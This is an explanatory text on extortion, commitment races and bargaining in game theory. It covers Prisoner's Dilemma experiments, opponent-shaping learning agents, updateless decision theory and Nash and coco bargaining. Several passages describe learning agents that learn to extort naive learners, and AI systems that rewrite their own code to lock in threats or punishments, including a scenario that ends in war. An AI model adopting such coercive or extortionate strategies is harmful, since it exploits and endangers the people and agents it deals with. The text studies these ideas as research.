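Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without being told how long the game would last or whether the opponent was human. The payoffs were Press and Dyson's, in units of ten euro cents. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous, with a strong and a mild version of each. The strong extorter enforced the same three-to-one ratio as the example above, but reacted twice as sharply to each outcome.

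The students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they faced. If they had, the strong extorter would have averaged about 37 cents a round. Instead it averaged 19.2 cents, and the mild extorter 20.8. Both extorters earned more than each opponent but less than the mild and strong generous programs, which averaged 23.5 and 23.7 cents. Students earned about 13 cents a round against the strong extorter and 28 against the strong generous program.

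The difference came from how often the students cooperated.

| | Against extortionate programs | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| **All rounds** | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| **First ten rounds** | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| **Last ten rounds** | 39.7% | 76.0% |

In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. A student who cooperated 10% less often against the strong extorter lost about 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced them.

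Students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar incentives, so Hilbe and colleagues argue that the students facing extortion did not just need longer to learn that cooperating earned them more. A habit of copying the opponent's last move could also explain part of the gap. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and defected more often, so students with this habit would have cooperated with them less. Whatever the students' motive, their refusals could not change the programs' strategies.

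How well people do as extorters depends on their position. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners, and partners could be replaced. Thirteen of the 29 powerful players became extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the powerful players who did not extort averaged 22.1.

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extorters earned less from the game than generous players and came out ahead only with a €10 bonus. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people tried to extort their opponents but succeeded only in games where extortion was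 part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

### Learners that shape other learners

Programs can also learn to extort without anyone giving them the formula. Machine learning researchers call an agent a *naive learner* if it adjusts its strategy to earn more but treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. An agent that accounts for its opponent's learning can try to steer that learning, which is called *opponent shaping*.

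Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained an agent on a game in which each step was a whole repeated game. After each step, the opponent updated its strategy and the agent chose a new one. The agent was rewarded for its total score over many updates, so it could gain by influencing what the opponent learned. Against naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned zero-determinant extortion. When Lu and colleagues gradually replaced the naive learners with copies of the agent, the copies learned to cooperate.

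Shaping also works in matching pennies, where the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), a win scored 1 point and a loss −1, and a shaping agent with a long enough memory averaged 0.9 points a round against a naive learner. The learner averaged −0.9, but would have averaged zero if it had chosen heads or tails with equal probability each round.

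Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* why two shaping agents can end up cooperating. An agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them. When it then meets another extorter, it earns more by cooperating more, as any victim does. Each agent therefore pushes the other towards cooperation, and both give up extortion.

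In groups that included naive learners, the shaping agents learned to cooperate even if they began by always defecting. They kept defecting when grouped only with each other, because none of them could observe how an opponent's learning responded to different strategies.

This also explains the mixed results of an earlier method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent adjusts its strategy by predicting how its opponent will respond over its next learning steps. Meulemans and colleagues found that two such agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both did badly.

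### Vulnerability as a route to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the division between naive learners and shaping agents. Their agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs that had random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they were facing from its moves alone.

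The agents therefore learned at two speeds. They adapted to the opponent within a game using the history of moves, and training changed the agents themselves between games. Weis and colleagues used two training methods, a standard one called A2C and a new one in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and favours moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

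Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and adopt the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting the way it adapted within each game.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more within a game, and training reinforced the change.

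On this account, the agents come to cooperate because adapting to an opponent makes them vulnerable to extortion. Weis and colleagues ran two further tests that support this. In one they told the agents who their opponents were, and in the other they removed the random programs. In both cases the agents no longer needed to identify and adapt to an opponent during the game, and they ended up defecting.

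The third stage was less reliable with A2C. The A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

They suggest that the same process could produce cooperation between the large models behind current AI systems, which also adapt to what they see in a conversation and train on very varied data. But their own agents were small networks playing a single game with two moves. Vulnerability to extortion led to cooperation only when both agents were vulnerable and still training. The frozen agent in the second stage adapted to its opponent just as readily, but the opponent extorted it.

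## Chicken between agents that race to commit

An agent that adapts to its opponent can lose to one that has already committed to a move. This can happen in a single round of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to go straight or swerve. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first.

| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
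| **Swerve** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

A driver does best by going straight if the other is expected to swerve, which yields 5 instead of 0, and by swerving if the other is expected to go straight, which yields −1 instead of −100. The game therefore has two pure Nash equilibria, in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

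The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver goes straight with probability *q*, going straight is worth −100*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 105*q*, and swerving is worth −*q*. These are equal when *q* is 5/104, or about 4.8%. If both drivers go straight with this probability, they crash about once in 433 games, and each gets an average payoff of about −0.05.

A driver can do better by making a commitment that the other can see. In the usual example, one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other must now either crash and get −100 or swerve and get −1, so the other swerves. The first driver gets 5 by giving up the option of swerving. But if both drivers throw out their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both.

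A driver can try to defend against this by refusing to look. A blindfolded driver can't react to a missing steering wheel, so an opponent who knows about the blindfold gains nothing by removing the wheel. If both wear blindfolds, they are back in the original game. But a blindfold is also a commitment, because its wearer has to act on a prior guess whatever the other driver does. If that guess leads the wearer to go straight, they are as committed to it as a driver who has thrown out the wheel.

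### Committing before learning

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the *commitment races* problem. He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their present options. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats they expect to work and give in to threats they believe. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other.

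These agents would make better commitments if they first learned more about each other. But once an agent learns that its opponent has committed, it will adapt to that commitment, so it has a reason to commit before finding out.

The choice between committing blindly and looking first is itself a game of Chicken. An agent that commits to going straight without looking gets 5 if the other has not committed and −100 if it has. An agent that looks first gets −1 if the other has committed and 0 if the other also looks first, assuming both would then swerve. These payoffs match the table, with committing in place of going straight. An agent should therefore commit blindly if it thinks there is less than a 5/104 chance that the other has committed. Two agents that both put this chance at 2% would both commit, each expecting to earn 2.9, and would crash.

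Defensive commitments can also cause disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for dividing gains, and they can give different shares. When the systems meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into war.

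Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do so. He also thinks AI systems could make more dangerous commitments than people can, because they could bind themselves by changing their code and more easily convince others that they had. He does not claim that such disasters are likely by default.

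### Threatening whatever the answer

Refusal protects an agent from blackmailers who act only if they expect to be paid. It works the same way against a driver who predicts the other driver's response before deciding whether to go straight. But some threateners may commit to going straight whatever they predict. The table lists the threatener's payoff first.

| | Target yields to threats | Target never yields |
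|---|---|---|
| **Threatener goes straight only if the target will yield** | 5, −1 | −1, 5 |
| **Threatener goes straight regardless** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the target's policy is already fixed, the threatener never gains by ignoring it. But a target that learns the threatener's policy first will adapt to it. If the threatener responds to its prediction of the target, the target does best by never yielding, and the threatener gets −1. The threatener gets 5 if it goes straight regardless, because the target then does best by yielding. The threatener therefore gains from committing unconditionally, and a target that refuses only when refusal would deter the threat yields to that commitment.

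The target can also commit never to yield, even to a threatener that has committed to ignoring refusals. A threatener that learns this before committing will swerve. Each side wants the other to adapt, and if both commit without learning what the other has done, both get −100.

Derek Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. He imagined people who cannot deceive one another and who normally never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, and uses the threat of a bomb to enslave the only other person on an island. The victim can escape by becoming a "threat-ignorer", since the bomber then has nothing to gain from threatening. Parfit remarks that the bomber foolishly failed to threaten to ignore this change.

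In Parfit's story, the bomber later forgets that the victim has changed and demands a coconut. The victim refuses and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse this demand. Defenders of FDT would reject judging the disposition and the act differently, but an FDT agent that refused would still die.

Some real threateners cannot predict how their victims will respond. One participant in an online discussion of extortion gave the example of ransomware criminals, who often can't tell in advance who will pay. Another replied that someone who threatened everyone would do badly in a population that refused extortion, and a third pointed out that refusers would do just as badly in a population of unconditional extorters.

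The Chicken payoffs are consistent with both points. Suppose a share *s* of opponents stand firm whatever happens and the rest give way to anyone who stands firm. Standing firm earns 5 − 105*s* on average. Always swerving earns −1, because even the flexible opponents go straight against an agent that always swerves. Standing firm is better only when *s* is below 2/35, or about 5.7%. The calculation is the same whether the agent is making a threat or facing one.

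### What could break the symmetry

An agent that expects to meet many stubborn opponents has less reason to be stubborn itself. Kokotajlo hopes this will discourage aggressive commitments, because people and AI systems may inherit or learn defences against exploitation. History also gives agents evidence about which ideas of fairness work well between groups with different customs. But an agent that commits early may not yet have this evidence.

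Similarity between the agents could also help. In a 2009 discussion that a reader of Kokotajlo's essay later found, someone suggested that an agent should not always choose to think less, because its opponent might then make the same choice. Two exact copies can foresee that each will get −100 if both commit blindly to going straight, and 0 if both look first and then swerve. The copies therefore have no reason to race, but two agents with different programs must first work out how closely their decisions are connected.

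Another suggestion is to make commitments conditional. An agent might commit to going straight unless it finds that the other agent has already committed. This avoids a crash, but it gives a payoff of 5 to any opponent who commits first. Kokotajlo objects that an agent also needs time to decide which exceptions to make. While thinking, it may realise that some opponent will threaten it regardless, and add an exception that amounts to giving in.

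The drivers would do better to let a shared coin toss decide who swerves. On heads, the first could go straight and the second swerve, and on tails the reverse. Each would average 2, compared with 0 if both swerved, and neither could gain by ignoring the result if the other followed it. But a driver who had already committed to going straight would not agree to the toss. Two drivers might also follow different rules, just as people who can't communicate may find different focal points.

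In extortion, the agents might be able to use the default outcome to settle who should give way. If both accept that the threatener is demanding something that belongs to the target, the target can refuse and expect the threatener to back down. Chicken has no such default unless the drivers already share a rule about right of way.

### Agent simulates predictor

An agent with more computing power does not necessarily win the race. In Gary Drescher's *agent simulates predictor*, an agent faces the two-box problem, with $1,000 in view and a closed box that may hold $1,000,000. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and find out whether it put the money in the closed box.

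Once the agent knows this, it sees no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor cannot simulate the agent in full, but it can work out that an agent reasoning this way will take both boxes. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

In the corresponding game of Chicken, a weaker reasoner realises that its opponent will simulate it and choose the best reply, so it goes straight. The stronger reasoner foresees this and swerves. It gets −1 because it predicted correctly, just as the UDT agent in Slepnev's number game got only 1 against a human who wrote 9.

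Each side can have some power to predict the other. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a formal model, also by Slepnev, in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, which can prove that the weaker system is sound. A UDT agent that searches for proofs leaves the $1,000 in one version of the problem but takes both boxes in another.

The agent can avoid this loss by choosing its policy before it has worked out too much. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a way to do this with a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, chooses a policy, and then runs it longer to get the information the policy will use. If the agent chooses early enough, the weaker predictor can foresee the policy. The agent therefore learns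 to choose a policy of leaving the $1,000, and the predictor fills the box.

But there is no principled rule for how early to choose. An agent that chooses too early may have nonsensical beliefs, while one that waits too long may already have learned something it would have done better to ignore. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* calls the method a "dirty trick" for this reason, and leaves open how such agents would play against each other.

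In Chicken, agents could also race to stop thinking first. Suppose one agent chooses after a second of computation and commits to going straight. If the other chooses after a minute and has worked out by then that the first is committed, it will swerve. The slower agent could have done better by choosing sooner, but if both choose after a second, they may crash.

Agents that rewrite themselves must also keep their policies when they do so. Early research considered agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, but Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Agents that reason with probabilities can avoid it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which such agents, including several kinds of UDT agent, keep their properties over time. This stability helps an agent keep a good commitment, but the agent still needs a way to choose which commitment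 to make.

### Order in logical time

An agent can commit first without committing earlier by the clock. Abram Demski uses the phrase *logical time* for the order in which conclusions depend on one another. Suppose a chess player imagines how the game would continue after a bishop move, sees that the move would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. The player's actual choice depends on the imagined game, so it comes later in logical time.

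When two agents try to predict each other, each tries to be later in logical time. Being later helps in matching pennies, where a player who knows the other's choice can always win. In Chicken, an agent may prefer to be earlier, so that the other learns its choice and adapts to it. Two agents could therefore race to commit even if they never meet, as long as each can reason about the other.

One way to picture logical time is as the order in which a program proves theorems, starting with the shortest proofs. A predictor with stronger axioms may find a short proof of something that the agent needs a very long computation to establish. The predictor is then earlier by one measure and later by another. Demski uses logical time as an aid to intuition and does not want to make it a formal theory.

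He also suggests that every game is, in a sense, a repeated game, because an agent can learn by considering simpler versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this could let agents use tit-for-tat in what looks like a single round. In Chicken, an agent might keep going straight in the simpler versions to teach its opponent to swerve in the real one. But both agents might try this, and repeated games usually have many equilibria. One reader questioned whether two agents would have any reason to use the same imaginary history.

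### Would competent agents race?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. He would refuse an unfair demand just often enough that making it brings no advantage. In the Chicken table, if the target goes straight against a committed driver slightly more than one time in 21, the committed driver averages less than the 0 each would get if both swerved. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find some general version of this reasoning, so that nobody gains by committing sooner or by being more sophisticated.

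Wei Dai is less confident. He has worked on the problem intermittently since 2009 without much progress, and says others got stuck at about the same place. He does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory. He thinks the solution may just be for each agent to make the cleverest commitments it can as quickly as possible, with some trading and cooperation along the way. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not resolve a basic structural problem, and said he was describing what a solution would need to achieve.

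Kokotajlo considered giving an agent an extra rule against doing anything it recognises as giving in to exploitation. In Chicken, such an agent would refuse to swerve for a bully. A critic pointed out that the bully might have an equally firm rule against compromise, so both would get −100. Kokotajlo accepted that the agent could still suffer this way, although the bully would not profit.

He also suggests that an agent could avoid thinking about other agents' commitments until it has worked out good principles for bargaining. It would then be harder to manipulate and less likely to make a foolish commitment. But if the opponent commits to going straight in the meantime, the agent still has to use its principles to decide whether to swerve or crash.

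Kokotajlo remains worried but expects advanced AI systems to handle these conflicts at least as well as people do, and probably better. Dai replied that people are quite bad at resisting threats, and that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might do no better. Kokotajlo agreed that this could be true of systems that defer to people, but thought systems that learn from people might surpass them.

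### The choice of prior

Martín Soto argues that UDT agents still face the race, which then depends on their priors, even though they can learn about an opponent without giving up a policy that was good in advance.

Suppose an agent faces a predictor who moves first. An ordinary predictor foresees the agent's whole policy and chooses the best reply, but a stubborn one always goes straight. Let *p* be the agent's prior probability that the predictor is stubborn.

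| Agent's policy | Payoff against an ordinary predictor | Payoff against a stubborn predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always go straight** | 5 | −100 | 5 − 105*p* |
| **Swerve if the predictor goes straight** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An updateless agent always goes straight if *p* is below 2/35. With *p* at 1%, its expected payoff is 3.95. If two agents both start at 1%, each expects the other to foresee its policy and swerve, so both go straight and get −100. An agent that starts at 10% swerves, so against an agent that starts at 1%, it gets −1 and the other gets 5.

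Yudkowsky objects that updatelessness should never make an agent afraid of information, since it prevents new information from harming the agent. Soto agrees that the agent can learn anything it likes, but asks whether it should let its action depend on what it learns. If it does, others may exploit that dependence, and if it doesn't, it may carry out a disastrous policy. The agent can't avoid this choice by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would itself depend on what it had learned.

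Another critic doubted that updateless agents could race at all, because each is a program whose output is already a mathematical fact. Neither decides first, however long each takes to calculate its answer. Soto replied that the agents still do not know those outputs. If an agent believes that going straight would make the other more likely to swerve, it has a reason to stop thinking before it discovers otherwise.

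As a compromise, the agent could ignore its observations when choosing a policy but always use the results of its own reasoning. It would then never have a reason to stop thinking. In Chicken, it would swerve after working out that its opponent's program was certain to go straight. This avoids a crash, but an opponent that knows the agent reasons this way can go straight and earn 5. Soto also doubts that agents can always separate observation from reasoning.

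Soto puts the probability that most superintelligent agents would easily coordinate without falling into commitment races below 50%. Greater intelligence may not be enough, because their opponents would be more capable too. He compares this to trying to beat a copy of oneself at Go, which gets no easier when both players improve. He also notes that agents that stake everything on their priors might not last as long as those that adapt, though agents that always adapt might lose most of their resources to exploitation.

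### Revising a commitment after learning of a new possibility

An agent may also make a bad commitment because some possibility has never occurred to it. *Open-minded updatelessness* lets the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of such a possibility. The agent works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If it instead simply updated on what it had just seen, it might give in whenever someone threatened it.

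Suppose an agent has never considered stubborn predictors, so it plans always to go straight and expects to earn 5. Then the predictor goes straight, and the agent realises that some predictors might be stubborn. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original policy and gets −100. If an open-minded agent decides it should have put the chance of a stubborn predictor at 10%, it sees that its original policy was worth −5.5 on average, so it swerves and gets −1.

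If the agent decides that the chance should have been only 2%, its original policy was still worth 2.9, so it goes straight and crashes, even though it can now be sure that this predictor is stubborn. Open-mindedness corrects a prior that left out a possibility, but an open-minded agent can still do badly by keeping a commitment when an unlikely possibility turns out to be true.

An ordinary predictor can exploit the agent's willingness to revise its policy. If the predictor foresees that going straight will make the agent think of stubborn predictors and swerve, it goes straight and earns 5. The agent gets −1 instead of the 5 it would have earned by keeping its original policy. Another version of open-minded updatelessness refuses to revise a policy when doing so would allow this exploitation. With a 10% chance of meeting a stubborn predictor, this version averages −5.5, compared with −1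 for the exploitable one. The developers of open-minded updatelessness considered both and prefer the exploitable version because it chooses the policy the agent would have wanted if it had known all the possibilities from the beginning.

One critic argued that an agent should allow from the start for possibilities it has not thought of. In the Chicken example, a 6% chance of facing an opponent who would go straight for some unforeseen reason would be enough to make swerving the better policy. Defenders of open-minded updatelessness agreed that this could help, but pointed out that the agent still needs a way to revise its policy when it learns what the unforeseen reason is.

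Kokotajlo objected that agents could now race to influence what others become aware of. An agent might commit to a strange strategy so that its opponents would add this possibility to their priors and adapt to it. A defender replied that the opponents would only be adapting to something they would have wanted to consider from the start. This is a reason for them to accept being exploited, but it does not stop others from trying. Open-mindedness also does not help two agents that already know about every possibility but both think stubborn opponents are rare. If each puts the chance of facing a stubborn opponent at 2% and expects the other to give way, they both go straight and crash.

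## Refusing unfair demands part of the time

Yudkowsky proposes avoiding commitment races by yielding to unfair demands only part of the time, so that an opponent never gains more on average from an unfair demand than from a fair agreement. This discourages opponents who can foresee it, and does less damage than total refusal when an opponent commits anyway. But the agent has to know what a fair agreement is, and the standards that theorists have proposed can give very different answers.

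### Dividing ten dollars

Suppose one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. If the responder will take any offer, the proposer can keep almost everything. If the responder refuses only offers below $5, a proposer who knows this does best to offer $5. But this responder gets nothing from someone who offers $4, even if the offer was an honest mistake.

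Yudkowsky's rule gives the proposer the same incentive at a lower cost. A responder who thinks an even split is fair accepts $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so asking for $6 earns the proposer slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. The table shows the break-even probabilities, and the responder accepts slightly less often than these.

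| Proposer asks for | Break-even chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$6** | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| **$7** | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 |
| **$8** | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| **$9** | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

In general, the responder should accept with a probability below

(proposer's fair payoff − proposer's payoff after a refusal) / (payoff demanded − proposer's payoff after a refusal).

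The total gain can vary with the terms. Tom Shlomi gives the example of a trade that would be worth $10 to each trader on fair terms, but one trader insists on terms worth $15 to himself and $4 to the other. The other trader should accept slightly less than two thirds of the time.

How far below the break-even point the responder should go depends on which other responders the proposer might meet. Suppose 10% of responders accept anything. To make unfair demands unprofitable, the rest must accept a demand for $6 less than 81.5% of the time and a demand for $9 less than 50.6% of the time. In a work of fiction where Yudkowsky presents the rule, children dividing 12 sweets learn to go further below the break-even point when offers are more unfair.

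The refusal also has to leave the proposer worse off. If the proposer can repeat the demand for $6 until somebody accepts, each refusal wastes only a little time. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a buyer who gets a small order at an unfair price and can then go next door for another.

### Yielding in Chicken

In the Chicken game used earlier, a shared coin toss is worth 2 to each driver, so 2 is a natural fair value. If an agent swerves with probability *p* against a driver who has committed to going straight, that driver averages 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 105*p* − 100. This is less than 2 when *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%.

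| Agent's response | Committed driver's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Always swerve** | 5 | −1 |
| **Swerve 97% of the time** | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| **Never swerve** | −100 | −100 |

Swerving 97% of the time is enough to make the committed driver regret not accepting the coin toss. The agent scores about 3 points less than if it always swerved, but 96 points more than if it never did.

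Whether this is worthwhile depends on the share *c* of opponents who commit whatever the agent's policy is. Suppose that the others foresee the policy and commit only if this earns them more than the coin toss. An agent that always swerves then gets −1 against every opponent. An agent that swerves 97% of the time averages 2 − 5.97*c*, which is better than −1 if *c* is below about 50%. An agent that never swerves averages 2 − 102*c*, which is better than −1 only if *c* is below about 2.9%.

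Under the rule, the agent responds in the same way to a driver whose commitment never depended on the agent's policy. Once the driver has committed, the agent would get −1 by swerving for certain, instead of the −3.97 it gets by following the rule. Schwarz's objection to refusing blackmail therefore applies here too, although the agent gives up much less.

The agent also has to know what its opponent stands to gain. If winning were really worth 10 to the other driver instead of 5, that driver would average 4.5 from the coin toss but 6.7 from committing against an agent that swerves 97% of the time. Supporters of the rule say an agent should refuse threats outright if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs.

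The formula also applies to Alice's button. Alice will spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000, so her fair payoff is the $10,000 she would have had without making a threat. The limit is (10,000 − 9,500)/(11,000 − 9,500), so Bob can pay slightly less than a third of the time without making the threat profitable. If pressing the button cost Alice nothing, he could never safely pay. If she enjoyed pressing it, even a policy of never paying would not deter her. The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the default outcome, which they often dispute.

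### When both sides are sincere

Yudkowsky first developed the idea for agents that honestly disagree about fairness. His example in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The agent thinks 12 each is fair, but its opponent thinks a fair outcome is 11 for the agent and 13 for itself.

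If the agent accepted those terms, other players would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can accept an outcome that gives it 10 and the opponent 11. The opponent then gets less than the 12 it would have received by agreeing to the agent's terms, and both still do better than if they had defected throughout. The agent can reach such an intermediate result on average by refusing unfair demands with some probability.

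Sincere disagreement about what is fair still costs money. Suppose Ann thinks she and Ben should split $10 equally, while Ben thinks he has earned $6 of it.

- If Ben asks for $6, Ann accepts slightly less than five sixths of the time. He averages about $5 and she averages about $3.33.
- If Ann asks for $5, Ben thinks she deserves only $4, so he accepts slightly less than four fifths of the time. Each averages about $4.

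They lose between $1.67 and $2 on average, although Ben could have guaranteed himself $5 by offering an even split. The loss grows quickly as their views differ more. If each believed they deserved $8, each would accept the other's demand less than a quarter of the time, and they would lose more than $7.50 on average.

Learning from refusals might help, as it does for the children in Yudkowsky's story, who play until they share an idea of fairness. One critic asked whether an agent that revises its standard after many refusals becomes exploitable again. But without revision, the critic thought, the rule might waste almost as much in complicated negotiations as never giving in would. A defender replied that grown agents with nothing in common probably shouldn't revise their standards, and certainly not towards a lopsided division.

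Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful arrangement in which each player decides only what the other gets. Ann would allow Ben $5 and Ben would allow Ann $4, so they would lose just $1. Ben can't increase his own share by claiming more, but he gets $5 even if he allows Ann nothing, so he can threaten her without losing anything.

Yudkowsky objected that if a few people were willing to accept less than half, everyone would have a reason to claim more, and two overclaimers would waste money whenever they met. A small penalty for overclaiming removes this temptation. One reader of the exchange expected the penalty to shrink towards zero as agents came to trust each other's decision procedures. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) describes a more general version, in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes where they don't feel exploited.

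An agent still needs a way to decide what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution to this problem and asks how to use it. Even an equal split is hard to define in terms of utility, because doubling all the numbers in someone's utility function changes what counts as equal without changing their preferences. People also tend to choose the standard that suits them, as Nalebuff (2019) observes. He negotiated with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to share a $5 million saving.

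### Bargaining between two vendors

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) compares several standards using an example of two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each day, a vendor can sell at the airport, which has 80 customers, or at the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and Vendor 2 makes $1. If both vendors choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Each cell lists Vendor 1's profit first.

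| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $400 between them. They could earn $680 if Vendor 2 went to the airport, but Vendor 2 would lose $20 by going.

The *Nash bargaining solution* starts from a *disagreement point*, the payoffs the players get if talks fail. In this case, these are $300 for Vendor 1 and $100 for Vendor 2. The solution is the available agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over this point. If the vendors can't pay each other, they can take turns having the beach to themselves. The product is largest when each vendor has the beach half the time, which gives them averages of $420 and $140.

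Using the product avoids the problem of scale. Doubling one player's utility doubles the product for every possible agreement, so the same agreement still has the highest product. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash also assumed that the two sides were equally skilled at bargaining and knew each other's preferences. If the vendors instead wanted equal gains in dollars, Vendor 1 would have the beach a third of the time, and they would average $360 and $160.

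Side payments remove this difference. The vendors can now choose the $680 plan and share the extra $280 equally, so Vendor 1 gets $440 and Vendor 2 gets $240. Vendor 1 sells at the beach and pays Vendor 2 $160 to stay at the airport.

### Threats and the cooperative-competitive value

Nash's first version of the theory took the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where the players can make threats. Each player first chooses what to do if talks fail, and the payoffs from these two threats become the disagreement point. A player chooses a threat for its effect on the final agreement, so it may be something they would not otherwise want to do. In the vendors' game, each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, so the answer is still $440 and $240.

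Kalai and Kalai reach the same result by splitting the game into two simpler ones. In the first, the vendors are a team, and each receives half of their combined profit. The second is a contest in which Vendor 1 wins half the difference between their profits and Vendor 2 loses the same amount. Each vendor's payoffs from the two games add up to their original payoff.

| Where the vendors sell | Team game: payoff to each | Contest: payoff to Vendor 1 |
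|---|---|---|
| **Both at the airport** | 80 | 40 |
| **Vendor 1 at the airport, Vendor 2 at the beach** | 220 | 20 |
| **Vendor 1 at the beach, Vendor 2 at the airport** | 340 | 260 |
| **Both at the beach** | 200 | 100 |

In the team game, the best outcome gives each vendor 340. In the contest, each vendor's best choice is to go to the beach, where Vendor 1 wins 100. Vendor 1 gets 340 + 100 = 440, and Vendor 2 gets 340 − 100 = 240. These totals are the *cooperative-competitive value*, or coco value. The vendors carry out the best plan from the team game, and the contest only determines the size of the side payment.

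When the players can pay each other, Kalai and Kalai argue, all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions give this value. They also report that it is the only solution with the following properties:

- The players earn the largest possible total.
- A player who earns more than the other in every outcome also gets more under the solution.
- Adding a fixed amount to a player's payoffs raises that player's share by the same amount.
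- Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- A player never loses by gaining a new strategy.

They acknowledge that the solution requires binding agreements with side payments and players who care only about average monetary payoffs.

### Paying for the ability to do harm

Suppose Vendor 2 acquires a button that destroys $200 of Vendor 1's profit and costs nothing to press. Vendor 1 now wins nothing in the contest, because if Vendor 1 goes to the beach and Vendor 2 presses the button, both end up with $100. The coco value becomes $340 each, so Vendor 2 gains $100, half the damage the button could do, without pressing it.

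*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by a writer who uses the name Diffractor, gives the general rule for two players. If one player gains an option that they don't care about but that their opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first player can demand $500 for not using it. Each player therefore has a reason to find ever worse ways to hurt the other. Nash's 1953 solution has the same flaw. His earlier solution avoids it only if the disagreement point stays where it was before anyone gained the option.

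Diffractor blames the assumption that gaining a new strategy never harms a player. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel can expect a sensible opponent to swerve. If someone then fits a wheel, the opponent can ask the driver to take turns swerving, so the driver may do worse. A bargaining standard that doesn't let a new strategy harm the player who gains it treats threats that players choose to make like facts they can't change.

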